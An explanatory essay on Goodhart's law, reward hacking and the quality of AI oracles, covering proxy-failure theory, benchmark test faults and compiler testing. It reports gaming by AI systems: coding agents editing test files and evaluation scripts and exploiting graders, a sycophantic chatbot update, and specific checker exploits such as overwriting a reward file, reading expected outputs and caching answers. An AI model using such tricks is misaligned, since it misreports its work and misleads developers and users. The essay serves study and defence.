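"Regressional" failure comes from luck. Choosing the highest score also means choosing a large error, as when a company tests 27 equally good chatbots on a voting leaderboard and publishes the best result. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this the most basic mechanism and the only unavoidable one, since every inexact measure contains some error.

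"Extremal" failure happens because extreme scores come from unusual situations, where the old relationship between score and target may not hold. One example is a gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was built for. A reward model that gives its top score to a rambling five-page answer fails in the same way, as does an evaluator that checks a function at eleven points and misses a wave that dips between them. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes this mechanism as especially frightening because a system can behave well for a long time and then change sharply with little warning.

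"Causal" failure occurs when somebody raises the score without improving the target. Scores on two exams may agree partly because some pupils are better at taking exams. If a teacher trains that skill, scores rise and the two exams agree less. The Kenyan pupils who seem to have learned never to leave an answer blank fit this description.

"Adversarial" failure requires a second party with its own goals. The standard example, which may not be true, is that the British authorities in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras and people started breeding them. In a better-documented case, publishers posted angrier material after Facebook began to reward comments.

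The boundaries between these types of failure are blurry. A teacher who alters exam marks is a case of causal failure if the teacher set up the measure, and of adversarial failure if the state set it up and the teacher wants a bonus. A coding agent that edits a test file is even harder to classify, because people disagree about whether it has goals of its own. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a reply to an early version of the scheme, objects that "adversarial" is too broad to be very useful and that "regressional" doesn't resemble what Goodhart was talking about. The second objection seems right, since luck inflates the winner's score even if nobody is trying to control anything.

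The scheme's most practical distinction is between selecting and acting. Luck and unusual extremes can make a measure misleading even when somebody only picks from what already exists, so more data and better statistics help. The causal and adversarial mechanisms involve somebody changing the world, and more data on how pupils or publishers behaved before there was a reward won't show how they'll behave once there is one.

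### Disappointment and harm

A score can promise too much and still be worth following. Suppose that V and X are independent, that both follow a bell curve and that both average zero. Then the expected value of an output with score u is:

expected V = u × var(V) / (var(V) + var(X))

Here "var" is the variance, a measure of spread. If quality and error vary equally, only half of a high score reflects quality, as with the reward models described earlier. An output that scores 4 then has an expected quality of 2, which is still far above average.

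The correction is easy to apply, which is why *Embedded Agency* calls regressional failure the easiest kind to beat. It matters most when some scores are noisier than others, because a candidate with a lower score can then have a higher expected value. If var(V) is 1, a candidate who scores 4 on a test with an error variance of 3 has an expected value of 1, while a candidate who scores 3 on a test with an error variance of 0.5 has an expected value of 2.

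The results change if the error is occasionally huge. A distribution is heavy-tailed if extreme values become rare more slowly than any exponential curve. A simple imitation is an oracle that is perfectly accurate except for a glitch that adds 100 points to one output in 10,000, regardless of quality. The table compares this oracle with the bell-curve one. Quality has a variance of 1 in both cases, and each entry is the average V of all outputs that reach the minimum score.

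| Minimum score | Bell-curve error | Rare glitch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1.3 | 2.4 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 3.1 |
| 4 | 2.2 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 2.7 | 0.0 |

The glitchy oracle is much better than the other when the minimum score is 3, but useless when it is 5. Outputs that deserve a score that high are so rare that nearly everything that passes is a glitch. Anyone who compared the two oracles under light optimisation pressure would therefore choose the wrong one for heavy pressure.

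*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves the general version for error that is independent of quality. If the error's tail is sufficiently heavier than that of quality, the expected quality of the selected outputs falls back to the ordinary average as the minimum score rises. If the error's tail is light enough and quality has no upper limit, expected quality instead grows without limit.

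They also show that heavy tails can make a common precaution in chatbot training ineffective: the penalty on KL divergence (how far the chatbot has moved from its starting point). For example, a chatbot could behave normally 99.9% of the time and otherwise give an answer that the reward model overrates by 10,000 points. Its average reward would rise by 10, although its behaviour would hardly have changed. When the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, such a chatbot can have an arbitrarily high average reward and an arbitrarily low penalty while being no better than the original.

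The errors of real reward models may be light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues examined the scores that two open reward models gave to tens of thousands of texts, and the scores mostly looked light-tailed. They also searched for strings of text that would get extremely high scores. If a chatbot gave the highest-scoring string they found 1% of the time, its average reward would rise by only 0.026, with a large KL divergence of 13.35. However, they couldn't search every possible text, and light-tailed scores suggest but don't prove that the errors are light-tailed.

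This seems to conflict with Gao and colleagues' finding that the true score falls under heavy optimisation. Kwa and colleagues think the score falls because the oracle's errors depend on the quality of the output. In one of their examples, the oracle is exact for very good and very bad outputs but has large bell-curve errors for mediocre ones. It is right on average at every level of quality, and its errors have light tails. Yet the highest scores go almost entirely to mediocre outputs that the oracle happens to overrate, so the gain from selection vanishes.

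*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) uses "weak" for cases where over-optimising a measure is useless for the goal and "strong" for cases where it is harmful. It proves that, in its model, the tail of the error determines which one happens. "Harmful" can mean worse than stopping earlier or worse than not optimising at all. Raising the minimum from 3 to 5 with the glitchy oracle gives a worse result than stopping at 3, but never a worse one than picking outputs at random. The real goal ends up below where it began only if high scores come at its expense.

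### When measured work displaces unmeasured work

A measure can be optimised at the expense of the real goal because people have limited time. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models an employer whose worker has several tasks, some easier to measure than others. The employer sets a wage and perhaps a bonus for measured results, and the worker then divides their effort to suit themselves. In the main version of the model, the burden on the worker depends only on their total effort, so an hour on one task is as tiring as an hour on another.

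In an example with invented numbers, a teacher spends *a* hours on skills that the exam covers and *b* hours on everything else, such as writing and curiosity. The school's benefit is 10√*a* + 10√*b*, so the first hours on each task add the most benefit. The teacher is happy to work 10 hours for a fixed wage, and working T hours in total places a burden of ½(T − 10)² on the teacher.

With a fixed wage the teacher doesn't mind how the hours are divided, so the school can ask for five of each. Now the school adds a bonus of 2 for each hour's worth of exam results. The teacher chooses *a* and *b* to maximise:

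2*a* − ½(*a* + *b* − 10)²

Moving an hour from *b* to *a* raises the first term by 2 and leaves the second unchanged, so *b* falls to zero. The teacher then adds hours until the loss from one more, T − 10, equals the gain of 2, which gives T = 12.

| Pay | Exam hours | Other hours | Benefit to the school | Teacher's cost | Benefit minus cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed wage | 5 | 5 | 44.7 | 0 | 44.7 |
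| Bonus of 2 for exam results | 12 | 0 | 34.6 | 2 | 32.6 |
| Bonus of 2 for both tasks | 6 | 6 | 49.0 | 2 | 47.0 |

The bonus makes the teacher work harder and more than doubles the time spent on exam skills, but the school is worse off. Even the best possible bonus for exam results alone, about 1.5, still leaves the school worse off than a fixed wage would, with a total of 32.8. So the school should pay a fixed wage, even though it has a perfectly accurate measure of exam skills and a teacher who responds strongly to money. Holmstrom and Milgrom offer this as one reason why real employers use bonuses much less than simpler theories predict.

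The last row assumes that the school can measure both tasks. The school has to pay the same rate for each, because otherwise the teacher would spend every hour on the better-paid one. If the second measure is noisy, bonuses make the teacher's income uncertain, and the school must compensate a teacher who dislikes risk. If that compensation is 1.5 times the square of the bonus, the best bonus for each task falls from about 2 to about 0.5. How much an employer should reward a well-measured task therefore depends on how well it can measure the tasks that compete with it.

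The all-or-nothing shift comes from the assumption that hours are interchangeable, but a teacher who loves history will go on teaching some of it. The evidence from schools is mixed. Chicago's teachers put less effort into science and social studies, but pupils in Andhra Pradesh improved in science when their teachers earned bonuses only for maths and language. Reading and arithmetic may help pupils learn science even though the subjects compete for teachers' effort.

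Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest two other remedies. An employer can put the easily measured tasks into one job with strong incentives and the rest into another job with weak ones. It can also forbid the tempting alternatives. Firms restrict personal business during working hours most severely when they can't measure the work. Moving a grader's files out of a coding agent's reach applies the same idea.

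### When the proxy leaves something out

A feed has limited space and limited attention from its users, rather than limited working hours. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyses this more general scarcity. In its model, people care about several attributes of the world, but a machine gets a proxy that covers only some of them and keeps raising its score on the proxy within the limits of what is possible.

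Their illustration is a feed with four attributes: advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The true value is the sum of the four, the proxy counts only the first two, and the squares of all four can't add up to more than 100. With invented starting values, and zero as the lowest possible value, the feed might develop like this:

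| Stage | Revenue | Engagement quality | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | True value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 3 | 3 | 6.4 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The early changes improve the feed because it started with too little of the two measured attributes. The later changes lose more than they gain, so the true value rises and then falls. The over-optimisation curve for chatbots has the same shape, but here the proxy measures both attributes, revenue and engagement quality, without error.

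Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that optimising any fixed, incomplete proxy will eventually push the true value below any level one cares to name. The theorem has conditions:

- More of every attribute is better, but limited resources force trade-offs between them.
- Pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. This tends to hold when each attribute matters less the more of it there is.
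- At least one omitted attribute can fall far enough to do that much damage.

The last condition limits the damage in the example. Diversity and well-being can't go below zero, so the feed can lose at most 4.7 points from its starting value. The damage would be much worse if the proxy omitted something that can get disastrously bad.

The theorem also assumes that nobody intervenes. If the machine must leave every omitted attribute unchanged, any gain in a suitable proxy is a real gain, but that instruction is hard to give for attributes nobody has listed. People can also keep updating the proxy so that it always covers whatever they currently care about most. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this works if the machine never reduces an omitted attribute needlessly and changes the world slowly compared with how often people review it.

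Repairing a coding agent's tests during training is one way to revise a proxy. Revision is harder for social media feeds because the harm takes longer to detect, and nobody can revise a proxy to protect an attribute before learning that the attribute has suffered. X can change the weight of a reply in its feed ranking within minutes, but finding out that users feel worse takes weeks or months.

Even a measure that includes everything people value can fail. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) extends the model to a machine whose objective includes all the attributes people care about, and finds conditions under which optimising its version of their values still leads to catastrophe. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) shows a simple way this can happen. Suppose a racing boat earns 100 points for finishing and then has to wait 999 turns for the next race, an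 average of 0.1 points per turn. If the designer also gives it 5 points for each bonus item to encourage progress, a boat that can collect one every turn will never finish, even though each item is worth only a twentieth as much as finishing. This closely resembles the real case of the boat that went round in circles.

### Proxies that nobody could game

These results raise the question of whether any proxy is safe. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) proposes a strict standard. A proxy is hackable if there are two policies (complete rules for how a system behaves) such that one scores higher on the proxy and the other scores higher on the true goal. Otherwise it is unhackable, and raising the proxy score can never reduce performance on the true goal.

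Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1 point.

- If the robot earns a point only for the attic, the proxy is hackable. It ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, and the owner disagrees.
- If the robot earns a point each for the attic and the bedroom, the proxy is unhackable. It ignores the kitchen, but it never ranks a worse choice of rooms above a better one.

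So an incomplete proxy can be safe, but the second result depends on the robot making definite choices. Suppose it can also toss a coin to decide what to clean. If it cleans only the attic, it earns 1 point from both the proxy and the owner. If it always cleans the kitchen, and cleans the attic only when the coin lands heads, it earns an average of 0.5 points from the proxy and 1.5 from the owner. The proxy scores the worse policy higher, so it is hackable.

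Skalse and colleagues prove that this is a general problem. If a system can choose among all policies, including random ones, the only unhackable proxies are those that rank every policy exactly as the true goal does or score all policies equally. The same holds if the choice is limited to policies that score nearly as well as possible, or to those with almost no randomness. This is because a policy's average reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action, so small changes in those frequencies can expose any difference between how the proxy and the true goal weight the actions.

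The theorem assumes a finite number of situations and actions, and rewards that depend only on the current situation and action. If the system can choose only from a finite list of policies, a useful unhackable proxy always exists, which is why the robot without a coin was safe.

The standard is also very demanding, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge. A proxy for washing dishes counts as hackable if some policy would solve climate change but leave the dishes dirty, because the proxy ranks that policy below one that only washes the dishes, while the real goal ranks it above. A dishwashing robot is unlikely to find such a policy. The theorem shows that a pair of policies ranked in opposite orders exists, but not that training will ever move from the better one to the worse one.

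### Stopping early

Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, studied how often optimising a proxy first raises the true reward and then lowers it. They generated many small artificial worlds, such as grids with rewards scattered over them, gave each one a true reward and a series of proxies, and trained a policy on each proxy with increasing optimisation pressure. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 experiments.

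The explanation is geometric. All possible policies can be pictured as points in a room whose flat walls are the limits of what is possible. Each reward has a direction in which it rises fastest, and the angle between two directions measures how much the rewards disagree. Suppose the true reward rises fastest towards the east and the proxy rises fastest 60° anticlockwise from east. Each step in the proxy's direction gains 1 unit of proxy reward and half a unit of true reward, so the two can rise together until the policy hits a wall and has to slide along it. If the wall runs 120° anticlockwise from east, each further step gains half a unit of proxy reward and loses half a unit of true reward.

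This suggests when to stop. Scale the proxy so that it rises by 1 per step in its best direction, and let θ be the largest angle that might separate it from the true reward. The rule is to stop when:

gain in proxy per step < sin θ

For 60° the limit is about 0.87. The policy gains 1 per step in the open room, so it continues until it reaches the wall, where the gain would fall to 0.5, below the limit. The rule prevented a fall in the true reward in every experiment.

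But the rule is pessimistic. If the wall ran 20° from east instead, each step along it would gain 0.77 units of proxy and 0.94 of true reward. The rule would still stop there, because the real goal could be any goal within 60° of the proxy, and continuing would reduce the reward for some of them. On average, stopping early lost between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the size and type of world.

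The guarantee also disappears if the estimate of θ is too small. Karwowski and colleagues suggest making that estimate with an expensive but trustworthy judge, such as an expert. People using the method therefore still need a good oracle, though less often.

### Is gaming inevitable?

The theorems support the claim that an inexact score will overstate the quality of whatever it selects. They don't support the stronger claim, implied by Strathern's version of Goodhart's law, that gaming always defeats the measure. Almost every oracle in these cases overstates quality in this way, often with little damage.

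Optimisation loses the whole gain only when the measure's errors are heavy-tailed or depend on quality. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, harm is unlimited only if the proxy is fixed, optimisation never stops, and the proxy omits an attribute that can fall very far. Nearly all proxies are hackable by Skalse and colleagues' definition, but only because it counts policies that systems might never find. When Karwowski and colleagues observed optimisation, the true reward didn't fall in about four-fifths of their experiments. That share is weak evidence about real systems, because they drew the worlds and rewards at random, but it does show that optimising a proxy doesn't always lower the true reward.

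The most defensible claim is that gaming becomes likely when there is an easier way to raise the score than pursuing the real goal, and something searches hard enough to find it. An exam that reuses last year's format has several such shortcuts. AlphaEvolve's hexagon problem has none, because the score is the goal. The Lean kernel also has none for the property it checks, which is whether the proof follows from the axioms.

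### The five cases side by side

| | Feeds | Schools | Chatbots | Coding agents | Proofs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who or what optimises | The ranking system and people who write posts | Teachers and head teachers | Training, and companies choosing between versions | Training, and agents as they work | Systems that search for proofs |
| What the oracle sees | Clicks, likes, replies, viewing time | Answers to one exam | Which answer people prefer | Whether the tests pass | Whether each step follows the rules |
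| What it omits | Regret, hostility | Untested skills and subjects | Mistakes readers can't spot, later effects | Untested cases, how the agent passed | Whether the statement means what people think |
| Speed of the loop | Seconds | About a year | A fraction of a second with a reward model | Usually minutes | Usually seconds or minutes |
| Is the gaming intended? | By some writers | Cheating is, narrow teaching often isn't | Not by the raters or, usually, the company | Agents' visible reasoning often describes it | Rarely |
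| Who bears the cost | Readers | Pupils | Users and people close to them | Developers and their customers | People who rely on the theorem |
| What exposed it | Asking users about each post | Second exams with nothing at stake | Complaints, experiments on users | Hidden tests, records of what agents did | Experts reading the statements |

The clearest pattern, in the last row, is that the score itself did not reveal the problem in any of the cases. Somebody had to collect a different kind of evidence, which was usually slower and more expensive than running the oracle. A faster loop allows more optimisation before that evidence arrives. OpenAI's flattering update reached all its users before anybody outside the company could complain, whereas a school can narrow its teaching only a little before the next exam.

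The differences in the row about costs may explain why some cases improved faster than others. A company that sells a coding agent loses customers if the agent only appears to fix bugs, so it has an incentive to repair the tests. Pupils can't change the exam that narrows their lessons, and a state that reports rising scores may not want to examine them closely. This is only a rough pattern from five cases that differ in many other ways.

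### People under incentives and trained models

All five cases have a gap between proxy and target. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) carefully compares drafting contracts with designing AI systems. In both, people have to turn what they want into rules or rewards and can't capture all of it. This explains well why the gap exists but less about how the other party will use it, so lessons from schools may not carry over to AI.

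Holmstrom and Milgrom's fixed wage works because a teacher has interests, habits and a conscience that the bonus didn't create, and so is willing to do a decent job without any reward for results. Training has no equivalent of a fixed wage. If every attempt by a coding agent gets the same score, each one is exactly average and the agent learns nothing. Developers can train less or use other rewards, but they can't remove the incentive and rely on goodwill unless earlier training has produced something like it.

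Conscience also seems to hold people back. Most of Chicago's teachers don't seem to have cheated, whereas the undefended model in the Tencent experiment ended up hacking in most of its attempts. The comparison is rough, because the researchers had first trained that model on examples of hacking. Still, a teacher who changes answers risks their career and may feel ashamed, while a model under training has only its earlier training to keep it from pursuing the reward.

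The source of the trade-off also differs. Teachers have to divide limited hours between tasks. An AI system has no working day, but its output may still force a trade-off, since a reply can't both tell users that they were right and tell them to apologise. Sometimes there is no trade-off, as when an agent that could have fixed a bug looks up the answer because that also works. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model needs only some limit on what is possible, so it applies to AI better than a model based on worker fatigue does.

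Tricks also spread differently. A teacher who finds a way to beat an exam may tell a few colleagues. When training reinforces a trick, every copy of the model has it, and text written by one model can pass it to the next, as happened with the goblins. But developers can study and correct a model in ways that no education ministry could with a teacher. Jacob and Levitt had to infer cheating from patterns in answer sheets, whereas developers can run the same model on the same task a thousand times, compare versions that differ only in the reward, read the model's visible reasoning and go back to last week's copy.

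A remedy that reduces misconduct in AI models may even increase it in people. Inoculation prompting, which gives a model permission to hack during training, reduced other misconduct in Anthropic's experiments. Few people would expect a school to become more honest if the head teacher said that changing answers was fine, and the effect has no obvious counterpart in the economics of bonuses.

The analogy works best for outsiders who respond to an AI system's scores, such as publishers writing for a feed and companies entering a leaderboard. They are people with ordinary incentives, so what economists know about bonuses applies to them directly. The analogy works least well for a ranking algorithm that has only found a correlation between insults and replies. Coding agents fall in between. Training selected their habits without anyone intending it, but some of them now work out how the grader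 operates and decide to exploit it, much as a worried teacher might.

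## Oracle quality: what it is, how it is measured and what it costs

An oracle that works well today may work badly once a teacher or a coding agent starts looking for its weaknesses, so a single accuracy figure can't describe its quality. Most of the five conditions in Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* concern an oracle's availability. Only low noise, which means that the verdict correlates closely with how good the solution is, concerns its quality.

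But the correlation depends on the solutions used to calculate it. Exam scores might track knowledge much less closely among pupils who have practised on past papers for a year than among pupils who have never seen one. None of the five conditions covers whether the correlation still holds after optimisation.

Wei also writes that benchmarks for hard-to-check tasks would be unlikely to become popular. This is probably true, and it weakens his evidence that AI solves whatever is easy to verify, because there are few popular benchmarks for hard-to-check tasks to compare with.

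### Qwen Team's three dimensions

Qwen Team includes the missing condition. It judges an oracle, which it calls a verifier, by three properties:

- scalability, which means that developers can get verdicts cheaply in the numbers that training needs;
- faithfulness, which means that the verdicts reflect what the user really wanted;
- robustness, which means that they stay faithful on unusual or hostile inputs and as training makes the model stronger.

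Scalability is the same as availability, and faithfulness and robustness are both parts of quality. According to Qwen Team, most approaches achieve only two of these three properties.

| Oracle | Scalable | Faithful | Robust |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unit tests | Yes | No, they cover a thin layer of intent | Relatively |
| A language model as judge | Yes | Yes | No |
| Expert human review | No | Yes | Yes |

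This is a useful rough guide, but some entries overstate robustness. Qwen Team's own agents tampered with evaluation scripts in about 8% of attempts, so unit tests are robust only if agents can't access them. Human review isn't always robust either, since training models on human approval made hurried reviewers accept more wrong programs.

Qwen Team also claims that no fixed reward can stay effective as a model improves. It supports this with Rice's theorem, which implies that no procedure can correctly answer a nontrivial question about what a program does for every possible program. The theorem is a weak argument because a developer needs an answer about only one program, which may come with a proof. The experience with coding agents is better evidence. But the claim is too strong for tasks such as the hexagon problem, where the score is the goal.

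### The arithmetic of error rates

Suppose 1% of an agent's attempts at a hard task are right. The oracle accepts every right answer and 2% of the wrong ones. Out of 10,000 attempts, it accepts all 100 right answers and 198 of the 9,900 wrong ones, so only 100 of the 298 accepted answers, about 34%, are right. The general formula is:

share of accepted answers that are right = *pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

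Here *p* is the share of attempts that are right, *a* is the share of right answers the oracle accepts, and *f* is its false-positive rate, the share of wrong answers it accepts. Throughout the table, *a* is 100% and *f* is 2%.

| Attempts that are right | Accepted answers that are right |
| --- | --- |
| 50% | 98% |
| 10% | 85% |
| 1% | 34% |
| 0.1% | 5% |

The oracle is the same in every row, but it is excellent for a strong agent on easy tasks and nearly useless for tasks that hardly any attempt solves. If only 1% of attempts are correct, its false-positive rate would have to fall from 2% to about 0.1% for 90% of accepted answers to be correct.

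False negatives matter less, but they still do harm. If the oracle also rejected half of the right answers, the share of accepted answers that are right would drop from 34% to 20%. A sound proof checker avoids this problem because *f* is zero, so rejecting good proofs only wastes time.

### The limit on trying again

A common way to get more out of a weak model is to let it keep trying until the oracle accepts something. With the numbers above, the results would be:

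| Maximum attempts | Right answer | Wrong answer | No answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1% | 2% | 97% |
| 10 | 9% | 17% | 74% |
| 100 | 32% | 63% | 5% |
| Unlimited | 34% | 66% | 0% |

More attempts raise accuracy a lot at first, but it never exceeds 34%, however much computing power is used. A model that is right 40% of the time on its first attempt will always beat this one.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found this limit in practice. They had models of different strengths write short programs, used a benchmark's standard tests as the oracle, and then ran the programs that passed on a much larger set of hidden tests. In one task, the program had to pick out the positive numbers from a list. One solution wrongly turned decimals into whole numbers but passed the standard tests because they contained no decimals.

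When weaker models wrote programs that passed the visible tests, those programs failed the hidden tests more often. Some models were so much weaker than GPT-4o that they couldn't have matched its first attempt even with unlimited tries. Poor tests on a few tasks caused most of the effect, so better tests for those tasks would have considerably raised the limit on what repeated tries could achieve.

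More attempts can also make things worse when wrong answers do damage. Suppose half of an agent's tasks are easy, with 50% of attempts right, and half are hard, with 1% right. The oracle accepts 2% of wrong answers, a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1 point. The average score per task is 0.24 with one attempt, peaks at 0.45 with six and falls to 0.32 with a hundred. The agent solves nearly all the easy tasks in the first few attempts, and most of the answers accepted after that are wrong answers to hard tasks.

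Stroebl and colleagues saw the same pattern. When the penalty for a wrong answer was four times the benefit of a right one, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models in that test. For some models, the share of wrong answers rose much more slowly with extra attempts, and the researchers couldn't explain why. The limit on useful attempts follows from arithmetic, but the exact numbers won't carry over to current agents because the models are old and the tasks were simple.

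### What training does to the error rate

When an oracle supplies the reward, its false-positive rate changes during training, because training strengthens whatever the oracle accepts, whether or not it is right. In the earlier example, the agent is right 1% of the time. If its 2% of accepted wrong answers all come from one trick, training can make that trick more common along with the right answers. The table shows what happens if both become 10 or 30 times as common.

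| Growth | Right | Trick | Other wrong answers | Pass rate | False-positive rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1% | 2% | 97% | 3% | 2% |
| 10 times | 10% | 20% | 70% | 30% | 22% |
| 30 times | 30% | 59% | 11% | 89% | 85% |

The oracle itself did not change, but the share of wrong answers it accepted rose from 2% before training to 85% afterwards. A measurement of its quality made before training would not have applied afterwards. An oracle's quality therefore depends on what is searching for weaknesses in it and how hard it searches.

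The share of accepted answers that are right stays at 34% throughout because the example assumes that skill and trickery grow equally fast, which will rarely happen. A trick that works on every task should spread faster than the skill needed to solve any one of them, as in the Tencent experiment with undefended tests. But learning to program properly helps on new tasks, whereas a mistake that slips past one careless test usually doesn't. Training on tests works as well as it does presumably because this second effect is often stronger.

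Current training runs are very large. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, describes a reinforcement-learning run with over 100 million attempts in four weeks. An oracle that wrongly accepted one attempt in 100,000 would have rewarded about 1,000 bad ones. Reflection reports that the model's capabilities kept improving as the company used more computing power for this training, with no sign of a plateau. This suggests heavy optimisation against imperfect oracles can still improve a model, although the evidence is itself a set of benchmark scores. Reflection had an outside security company, Gray Swan, test the model for reward hacking before release.

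### How often benchmark tests are wrong

SWE-bench consists of real bugs from open-source projects, and its oracle is a set of tests, most of which come from the people who fixed the bugs. But *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) recounts that when 93 developers screened 1,699 of the tasks, they flagged 61.1% for tests that could reject valid solutions. OpenAI built SWE-bench Verified from 500 of the tasks that survived the screening. A year later, 26 of those 500 turned out to have tests that accepted wrong fixes.

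In February 2026 OpenAI stopped using this benchmark too. *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. At least 82 of them (59.4%) had tests that reject working solutions. Such tests make models fail, so they are likely to be more common among the audited problems than in the rest of the benchmark, and The Decoder is wrong to apply the percentage to the whole benchmark. If none of the other 362 problems had such tests, the overall figure would be about 16%.

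Qwen Team found that faults were similarly concentrated in its training tasks. Tasks that its model never solved were much more likely to have vague instructions or tests of something the instructions never mention. The team had an AI reviewer filter out the faulty tasks, and training on the rest gave better results on two of three benchmarks and about the same on the third. The reviewer was good at spotting unclear instructions but less good at spotting tests that didn't match the instructions.

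Tests that reject working solutions also change what a high score means. The best scores on SWE-bench Verified rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before OpenAI published its audit. A model can still pass a faulty test if its solution happens to match the details the test requires, or if it has memorised the original fix. According to The Decoder, OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview could all reproduce some original fixes from memory. Scores near the top of the scale probably reflected memory as well as skill.

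The Decoder also points out that OpenAI may have had a strategic motive, since leaked benchmark answers can make rival models look better. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as the replacement, although it estimates that about 30% of that benchmark's tasks are broken.

A simpler weakness was that some official checkers ran the tests in an environment the agent could modify and accepted whatever results came out. Zhang and colleagues describe an exploit of this weakness that solved no tasks but scored 100% on SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro and Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks.

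Even tests that correctly check what a program does can miss other things people care about. When METR asked open-source maintainers to review agents' fixes that had passed SWE-bench Verified's tests, the maintainers would have accepted only about half. The rejected fixes may still have worked, since they also turn down code that is hard to read. The agents also had no chance to revise their fixes after comments, as a human contributor usually would. In Stroebl and colleagues' experiment, programs that passed the standard tests but failed the hidden ones also tended to break the naming and commenting rules the models had been given.

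### A compiler with a 99% pass rate

Compilers are useful for studying test suites because researchers have an independent way to find compiler errors. In early 2026 Anthropic had 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 write a C compiler. According to company figures given in *Evaluating Claude's C Compiler Against GCC* (2026), they produced 100,000 lines of code in two weeks for $20,000, and the compiler passed 99% of the "torture test" suite for GCC, a widely used open-source compiler.

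Regehr (2026) writes in *Zero-Degree-of-Freedom LLM Coding using Executable Oracles* that the compiler still had 34 miscompilation bugs that were easy to find. In a miscompilation, the compiler produces a program that does the wrong thing and gives no warning.

Regehr's research group built two tools, Csmith and YARPGen, that find such bugs by generating random C programs. Both can generate new programs all night. YARPGen computes what each program should print and compares this with the actual output. Csmith doesn't compute the correct output, so testers compile the same program with two different compilers. If the results differ, at least one compiler is wrong.

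Human programmers make such mistakes too. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) reports using Csmith to find more than 325 previously unknown bugs. Every compiler they tested silently produced wrong code for some valid program. But Regehr considers the bugs in Claude's compiler more basic than those his group finds in serious compilers.

In an earlier post, Regehr (2026) describes repairing the compiler. Other people had found that it miscompiled 14 of 101 programs from Csmith and 5 of 101 from YARPGen. He gave each failure he found to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which fixed the bug and added a test. After 11 fixes, about 200,000 new programs from each tool produced no miscompilations. Regehr doesn't explain why his later post counts 34 bugs.

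The repair is also evidence that Claude's compiler was mostly a real one, with gaps where the tests had gaps. As Regehr points out, the agents could have built something so specialised for its test suite that it couldn't handle C in general. The fake compiler in SpecBench, which looked up stored answers, was that specialised. The gaps in Claude's compiler are therefore a better example of poor oracle coverage than of deliberate gaming.

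The tests didn't measure how fast the compiled programs ran. The agents wrote an elaborate set of optimisation steps that made very little difference to the output. Regehr guesses that the agents would have done much better if they could have seen how many instructions each compiled program executed, though he calls this pure speculation.

### Measuring an oracle against people

The most direct way to measure an oracle's quality is to compare its verdicts with careful human ones. Froger, Andrews and colleagues (2026) built *Gaia2*, a benchmark in which agents run errands on a simulated smartphone, such as rescheduling a meeting. Their checker compares every action that changes something with a solution written by a person. It requires exact matches for things like ID numbers and uses a language model only for free text. They used 450 hand-labelled runs to test both this checker and a language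 model that judged the runs by itself.

| Checker | Agreement with people | Accepted runs that were right | Right runs it accepted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Language model alone | 72% | 53% | 83% |
| Full checker | 98% | 99% | 95% |

These figures imply that about a third of the runs in the sample succeeded, and that the language model accepted about a third of the failed runs while the full checker accepted less than 1% of them. If only 1% of runs had succeeded, about 70% of the full checker's acceptances would have been correct, compared with under 3% of the language model's. Published accuracy figures should therefore include the success rate of the agents they were measured on.

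### Damaging good answers and attacking the checker

Human labels are expensive, so developers also make test cases whose correct verdict they already know. Zhang and colleagues did this to find out which official benchmark checkers they could trust. They start with a known good solution and damage it, for example by removing one line from a correct fix or corrupting one output file. An oracle that still accepts the damaged version has probably missed something. They then:

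1. confirm that the checker accepts the original solution and rejects at least one of the other versions;
2. delete one of the checker's own checks and see whether any verdict changes, since otherwise the test cases never exercised that check;
3. settle surprising verdicts by hand;
4. run everything three times to make sure the verdicts don't vary.

A damaged solution is a fairly weak opponent, because nobody designed it to fool the checker. Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026), in *Multi-step SWE*, went further and attacked their own checkers before releasing them. Their benchmark has 69 programming tasks, each a chain of 5 to 15 steps in which the agent builds on its own earlier code. Several attacks worked at first:

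- A background process overwrote the file containing the reward with a 1. The score now travels through a channel that the agent can't write to.
- A program read the expected outputs from the disk and passed 62 of 133 cases. The agent's code now runs without permission to read them.
- In a task about making encryption faster, a program stored its outputs and reused them when the same inputs came up again. It appeared to run 194 times faster, compared with 38 times for the human-approved solution. The checker now changes the inputs every time.

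Zeng and colleagues also give agents some public checks but grade the agents mostly on hidden cases. They write the tests and the instructions from the same source, such as a programming language's official specification, so that the two don't contradict each other. Experts then do two rounds of review, looking for anything the checker requires that the instructions don't mention.

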